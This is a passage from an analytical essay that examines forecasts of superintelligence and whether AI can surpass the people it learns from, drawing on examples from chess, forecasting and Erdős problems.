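The middle row uses their own estimate. They asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best person instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. Research taste, their term for choosing better experiments and learning more from them, accounted for a factor of 3.25. Two such gaps multiply to about 10, so they estimate that a superintelligent researcher would make progress about 10 times as fast as a superhuman one.

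These eight answers are guesses, because no company has ever had a staff made up entirely of researchers as good as its best one. Squaring the answers to cover two gaps also magnifies any error, since a true factor of 2 would give 4 and a true factor of 5 would give 25.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later and more detailed forecast, keeps the two gaps but measures the superintelligent researcher's lead in standard deviations. The best of a thousand people is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so two more gaps of that size reach 9.72. On a bell curve, about one person in 8 × 10²¹ is that good, which is one person in the combined population of roughly a trillion Earths where everyone is a trained researcher.

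The new definition stops working if human ability has a ceiling. It takes the share of people the AI would beat in an imagined, unlimited population and converts that share into standard deviations above the median. Any AI above the human ceiling would beat 100% of people, so its score would be infinite whether it was just above the ceiling or a thousand times better than that.

We can test the method on skills whose limits we know. Suppose a typical competitor solves the Rubik's Cube in 30 moves, while the record mean is 19.33. If we subtract the difference between them from the record twice, we get −2 moves. If we instead reduce the record by the same proportion twice, we get 8 moves. Both results are impossible, because a typical scramble needs about 18 moves.

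In chess, the result depends on who counts as typical. If the typical player is a grandmaster rated 2500, adding two more gaps to Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 gives 3646, close to the best engines today. If the typical player is a club player rated 1600, it gives 5446, which is probably well beyond perfect play. The later model addresses this for general superintelligence by defining the median professional as the median of everyone who took the SATs, the American university entrance tests, if all of them had trained for the job. This makes the definition more consistent between professions, but the limit of a skill could still be less than two gaps above the best human.

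### Where the estimates put the limit

Kokotajlo and Lifland believe the best possible research taste is at least 1,000 times better than the best human's. They see no sign that returns diminish sharply near the top of the human range, and no reason to think people are near the limits of general intelligence.

Some people base their estimates partly on an analogy with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. Similarly, the best possible human researcher might be as far above today's best as today's best are above their more typical peers. They suggest that if there were a thousand or a million Earths, someone on one of them might have about 10 times the research taste of anyone alive. They call this argument "highly speculative".

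Their other assumptions imply a smaller number. They assume that the logarithm of research ability follows a bell curve, and that the best person in a company has 3.25 times the median's taste. If the company has a thousand researchers, a million Earths with one such company each would have a billion. The best of those would have about nine times the median's taste, which is only 2.8 times that of the best researcher in the original thousand. The figure would be higher if exceptional people were more common than the curve implies, but eight survey answers are too few to establish that.

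Even if the best possible person is 10 times better than today's best, the remaining factor of 100 has to come from minds unlike ours. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that AI designers can change what is fixed in people, such as brain size and how the brain learns. But they have no data on how much this would help, and they compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea until he can no longer stand and wonders how deep it gets miles from shore.

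Other models of AI progress also have to assume a limit, and the assumed limits differ enormously. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Epoch AI's model GATE by default lets AI software become at most 10,000 times as efficient as today's, which they think is far too low. An earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson allows a trillionfold improvement. In the AI Futures Model, progress levels off at "the limits of intelligence", which AI Futures Project says usually have little effect on the path to superintelligence. The modellers chose these limits, so the models aren't evidence that the real limits are far away.

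Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that people working without AI's help or more computing power would need 95 years to turn a superintelligent researcher into a general superintelligence. They acknowledge that this estimate is very uncertain, and their 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

### Adding up speed, memory and copies

The superhuman researcher in *AI 2027* has no better judgement than the best person. Its advantage comes from speed and numbers. With 30 times as many workers, each 30 times as fast, a company would have 900 times as much labour, even before counting the fact that every worker is as good as its best. But Kokotajlo and Lifland expect this to speed up progress in AI software only about 25 times. One of their calculations goes like this:

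| Change | Effect on the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times faster | × 7 |
| There are 30 times as many workers | × 3 |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | × 2.5 |
| The workers are all alike and share blind spots | × about 0.5 |
| All together | × 26 |

Most of the loss occurs because researchers also need computers for their experiments, and the computers don't get faster. Someone who thinks 30 times as fast has one-thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess, from informal polls of researchers, that this would cut progress per hour of thought to 22% of its usual rate, which would reduce a 30-fold speedup to about 7-fold.

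When people estimate AI's advantages separately and multiply them, the total depends on how finely they divide the advantages. One such estimate, of the ways a superhuman researcher could help, came to 417 and was rejected because it "feels too high". An earlier survey of five current and former employees of leading AI companies had a similar problem. Asked how much faster AI would advance if everyone had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast, they gave an average answer of about 5 times. When they estimated the separate effects, such as better debugging and smaller experiments, and these were multiplied, the average was about 14 times. People may be too optimistic about each effect, or the effects may overlap.

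The benefit of a better memory is harder to quantify. It would help a doctor whose patient has a disease described in one obscure paper, but not one whose patient's scan is too blurred to read. Speed also seems to matter much more in some tasks, such as persuading people by text, than in others, such as forecasting elections.

Extra copies of an AI help least when all of them must answer the same question. If they always give the same answer, a thousand copies are no more accurate than one, though they could still get through far more questions by working on different ones.

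### No reason to stop at the human level

Shah and colleagues (2025) make a weaker claim in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They assume that AI will keep improving after it matches the most capable people, and they call this "no human ceiling". The assumption matters for their plans because a person may be unable to judge the work of an AI that is better at the job.

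The researchers give three reasons to think AI could exceed human experts. AI already outperforms people in several domains. AI systems are becoming more general, so they may become superhuman at more things. And the researchers know of no principled argument that progress would stop once AI equals the best people.

The first reason is well established, but many of the clearest examples are games, where a program can practise millions of times and always learns who won. The same may not happen in work where practice is expensive and feedback is slow. The trend towards general systems doesn't show that they will also become better than people at each task. So the case rests mostly on the lack of an argument that a barrier exists.

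AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes the same case against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people are near the limit in forecasting and persuasion. It argues that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so it would be a strange coincidence if they had reached the best possible accuracy. It adds that someone looking for the human limit in forecasting might have pointed to professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters in 2020, and that a better method came along each time.

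This is a good argument against treating the human record as the best possible performance, but it doesn't show that the gap between them is large. AI Futures Project accepts that there may be little room left for improvement in forecasting. In some other tasks, such as checkers or *Super Mario Bros.* speedruns, people have searched for improvements so thoroughly that the record is almost as good as possible. AI could pass the human record in all of these tasks and still be only slightly better.

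The way language models are trained could also limit them, regardless of the task. They learn first by predicting text, most of which people wrote. If they only imitate people, their ability may plateau at the human level.

### Can an imitator beat the people it learned from?

A majority vote can be right more often than any single voter. Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.441. So the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such judges, it is right about 92% of the time.

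An AI that learned to give the judges' most common answer would therefore beat every one of them without knowing anything they didn't. Formulas built to imitate clinical psychologists' judgments usually beat the psychologists for a similar reason.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that a chess model can outperform the players it learned from. They trained a language model on records of online games by players rated no higher than 1,000. The model estimates how likely such players are to choose each possible next move. When the researchers made it nearly always play the most probable move, its rating was about 1,500. Weak players blunder often, but in different ways, so the move they choose most often is usually better than any one player's move.

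A model trained on games by players rated up to 1,300 also became stronger than those players, but one trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the second model's training games were not diverse enough, which matters because voting cancels only the mistakes that people make independently.

Majority voting makes shared mistakes more common. If each of three judges is right only 40% of the time because something misleads them all in the same direction, the majority is right 35.2% of the time. A program that copied Go professionals' most common moves would have picked up their old prejudice against the early 3-3 invasion, however many games it studied.

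The economist Tom Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, describes four ways, besides removing noise, for an AI to outperform the people it imitates. The simplest is specialisation. People tend to write about what they know, so an AI that predicts the usual answer will answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist, which no single person could do. But it will also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer, so this works only where the people who write most about a subject are the ones who understand it.

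Cunningham also distinguishes four grades of superhuman performance. Suppose Ann and Ben estimate two quantities. Ann's answers are too high by 1 and 5, and Ben's are too low by 7 and 1. Ann's mean squared error is 13 and Ben's is 25.

| Grade | What the AI has to match or beat | Squared error in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average of the people's errors | 19 |
| Medium | The error of the people's average answer | 6.5 |
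| Strong | The error of the best person | 13 |
| Super-strong | The best person on each separate question | 1 |

An AI that averages the two people's answers beats both of them here, because their errors are in opposite directions. An AI that answers the first question like Ann and the second like Ben gets an error of 1, which only equals the super-strong standard. To do better than the best person on each question, an AI has to produce something neither of them knew.

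Cunningham suggests ways an AI model could do better than the people it learns from. It might fill a gap between two people's knowledge. If one person has measured the height of the ground in the west and another in the east, a model that learns from both may estimate the height in between better than either person could. It might also start with better assumptions about which patterns are likely, and so find a cycle in old astronomical records that the people who wrote them had missed. Its answer might then depend on how you ask. If you ask where Venus will be on a certain date, it might answer as those people would, but if you ask it to continue the record of observations, it might give the true position.

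The last method uses what people know but can't put into words. For example, many people can recognise a good summary but can't write one. In an experiment Cunningham describes, researchers trained a model on people's judgments of summaries, and people then preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. He warns that the human writers may have been aiming for something other than what the raters wanted.

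In 2023, Cunningham found few clear examples of language models doing better than people. One reason is that many tests treat human answers as the correct ones. If a test defines the meaning of a sentence as what most people take it to mean, no AI can understand the sentence better than most people do.

A 2026 test of research judgement can show how well AI predicts experts' opinions, but not how far its judgement could exceed theirs. Anthropic had Claude write proposals for AI safety research and asked researchers in the field to rate them. It then kept the pairs of proposals on which the researchers largely agreed, and scored AI models on whether they preferred the same one. Human experts score 77%. An AI with much better judgement might reject a popular proposal that would fail, and it would lose points for that. The test also leaves out the pairs on which researchers disagreed, where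 better judgement might have been most useful. It therefore can't be used to check the factor of 1,000 that Kokotajlo and Lifland assume.

Companies train today's leading AI systems to imitate people, but also train them on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and reward whatever works, even if no person would have tried it. AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely from its own games. An AI that can practise and find out whether it succeeded needn't be limited to the level of the people it first learned from, though it might be if the only way to check its answers is to ask people.

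### Should people be allowed to use AI too?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object to comparing AI with human experts in this way. People today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, but they can change the planet's climate because their knowledge and tools have grown. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is another such tool, so we should compare it with "people acting with the help of AI". They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people.

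For many decisions, AI should be compared with experts who use AI. A hospital that is thinking of letting an AI read X-rays by itself should compare it with radiologists who use the AI, because that is the alternative. The hospital would learn little from comparing it with radiologists working without computers. If radiologists using the AI make fewer mistakes than the AI alone, they still add something, no matter how badly they would do on their own.

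But comparing a human-AI team with the AI alone doesn't measure how far AI exceeds unaided people. Someone who accepts every answer the AI gives does exactly as well as the AI, even if they understand nothing, so the best possible team can never be worse than the AI alone. If a team and an AI score the same, we have to find out what the person contributed.

People using a good tool can do worse than the tool alone because they overrule it at the wrong times. This may be why the experienced clinicians who saw a formula's diagnoses were slightly less accurate than the formula.

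The writer Gwern, quoted in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, calls a program "superhuman" when it beats the best person and "ultrahuman" when no person can improve its results. Chess programs reached the first stage in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Kasparov went on to promote "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help, and for years a good human partner improved the computer's play. According to the newsletter, people had stopped contributing anything by 2020, which would put the two stages 23 years apart.

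The end of that period is hard to date because by then the strongest engines and teams mostly drew their games. If chess is a draw with good play, we would see draws whether the human partner added a little or nothing, so the draws are partly a ceiling effect. But an engine that no longer loses to teams hardly needs a human partner, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that in chess a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

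Those who raise this objection consider chess exceptional, and in most other jobs people may keep adding to what AI can do alone. In persuasion, for example, nobody has tested whether a team of people using AI would do better than AI alone. The objection holds wherever such teams do better, even though it fails in chess.

AI Futures Project replies to the objection by citing a satirical 2017 paper by Garfinkel and others, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*. The paper uses familiar arguments against superintelligence to conclude that no machine can be larger than a person. One argument is that size is hard to define, since a snake may be longer than a man but thinner. Another is that a person and a train together are larger than either alone. The satire is an effective reply to the claim that the comparison is meaningless, because a jumbo jet is larger than a person on any sensible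 measure. It doesn't answer the practical question of whether a particular job goes better with a person involved.

That question also gets harder to answer as AI improves. A person who checks an AI's work with the help of a second AI may catch more mistakes than she would alone, but she then has to trust the second AI. People's unaided ability still matters for deciding how closely they could supervise an AI they don't trust.

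### Solving problems that nobody has solved

In research mathematics, AI could solve problems that no person has solved, even with tools. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language, so judging whether it is correct doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But mathematics has no known task optimum, since nobody knows how many open problems a perfect mathematician could solve, or how quickly.

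The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and researchers now use many of them to test AI. Famous mathematicians have tried and failed to solve some of them for decades, while others have had little attention since Erdős wrote them down. An announcement that an AI has solved a few is hard to interpret without knowing how many it tried. A fixed list, such as Epoch AI's set of 68 open Erdős problems from September 2026, helps because it lets us count the failures too.

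If an AI solves 10 of the 68 problems, it has beaten the human record on each of those 10, because no one had solved them before. That proves there was room to improve on the record, but not that the AI has exceeded the practical ceiling, since a good mathematician might have solved several of the 10 in a month if she had ever tried.

A problem listed as open may also have been solved already. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. Searching the literature that well is useful, but people had already solved more of the problems than the website showed.

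Solving 10 of the 68 problems also wouldn't show that the AI is better at mathematics than people are, because the list includes only problems that people have so far failed to solve. To see who is better overall, researchers would have to give both the same new problems and the same amount of time. Even that comparison wouldn't show how close the AI is to the best possible score, because some problems may have no proof that anyone could ever find. If only 12 of the 68 can be solved, an AI that solves 10 is near the limit, but if all 68 can be, it is still far below it.

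It is just as hard to say how far ahead of people the AI would be. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure AI's advantage in research by how much longer unaided people would take to make the same progress. If mathematicians would have found a proof after ten more years and an AI finds it in a day, the AI is about 3,650 times as fast. If mathematicians would never have found it, the ratio is infinite, and Kokotajlo and Lifland admit they don't know how to handle that case. We can't tell from the proof alone whether mathematicians would have found it in ten years or never.

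We could learn more from whether mathematicians can use the proof's method afterwards. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, four chess grandmasters found more of its moves in new positions than they had before. If mathematicians who read an AI's proof can use its method to solve related problems without help, they had lacked an idea that people can use. If experts can check every step but still can't use the method themselves after years of study, that would be better evidence that the AI had passed a human limit.
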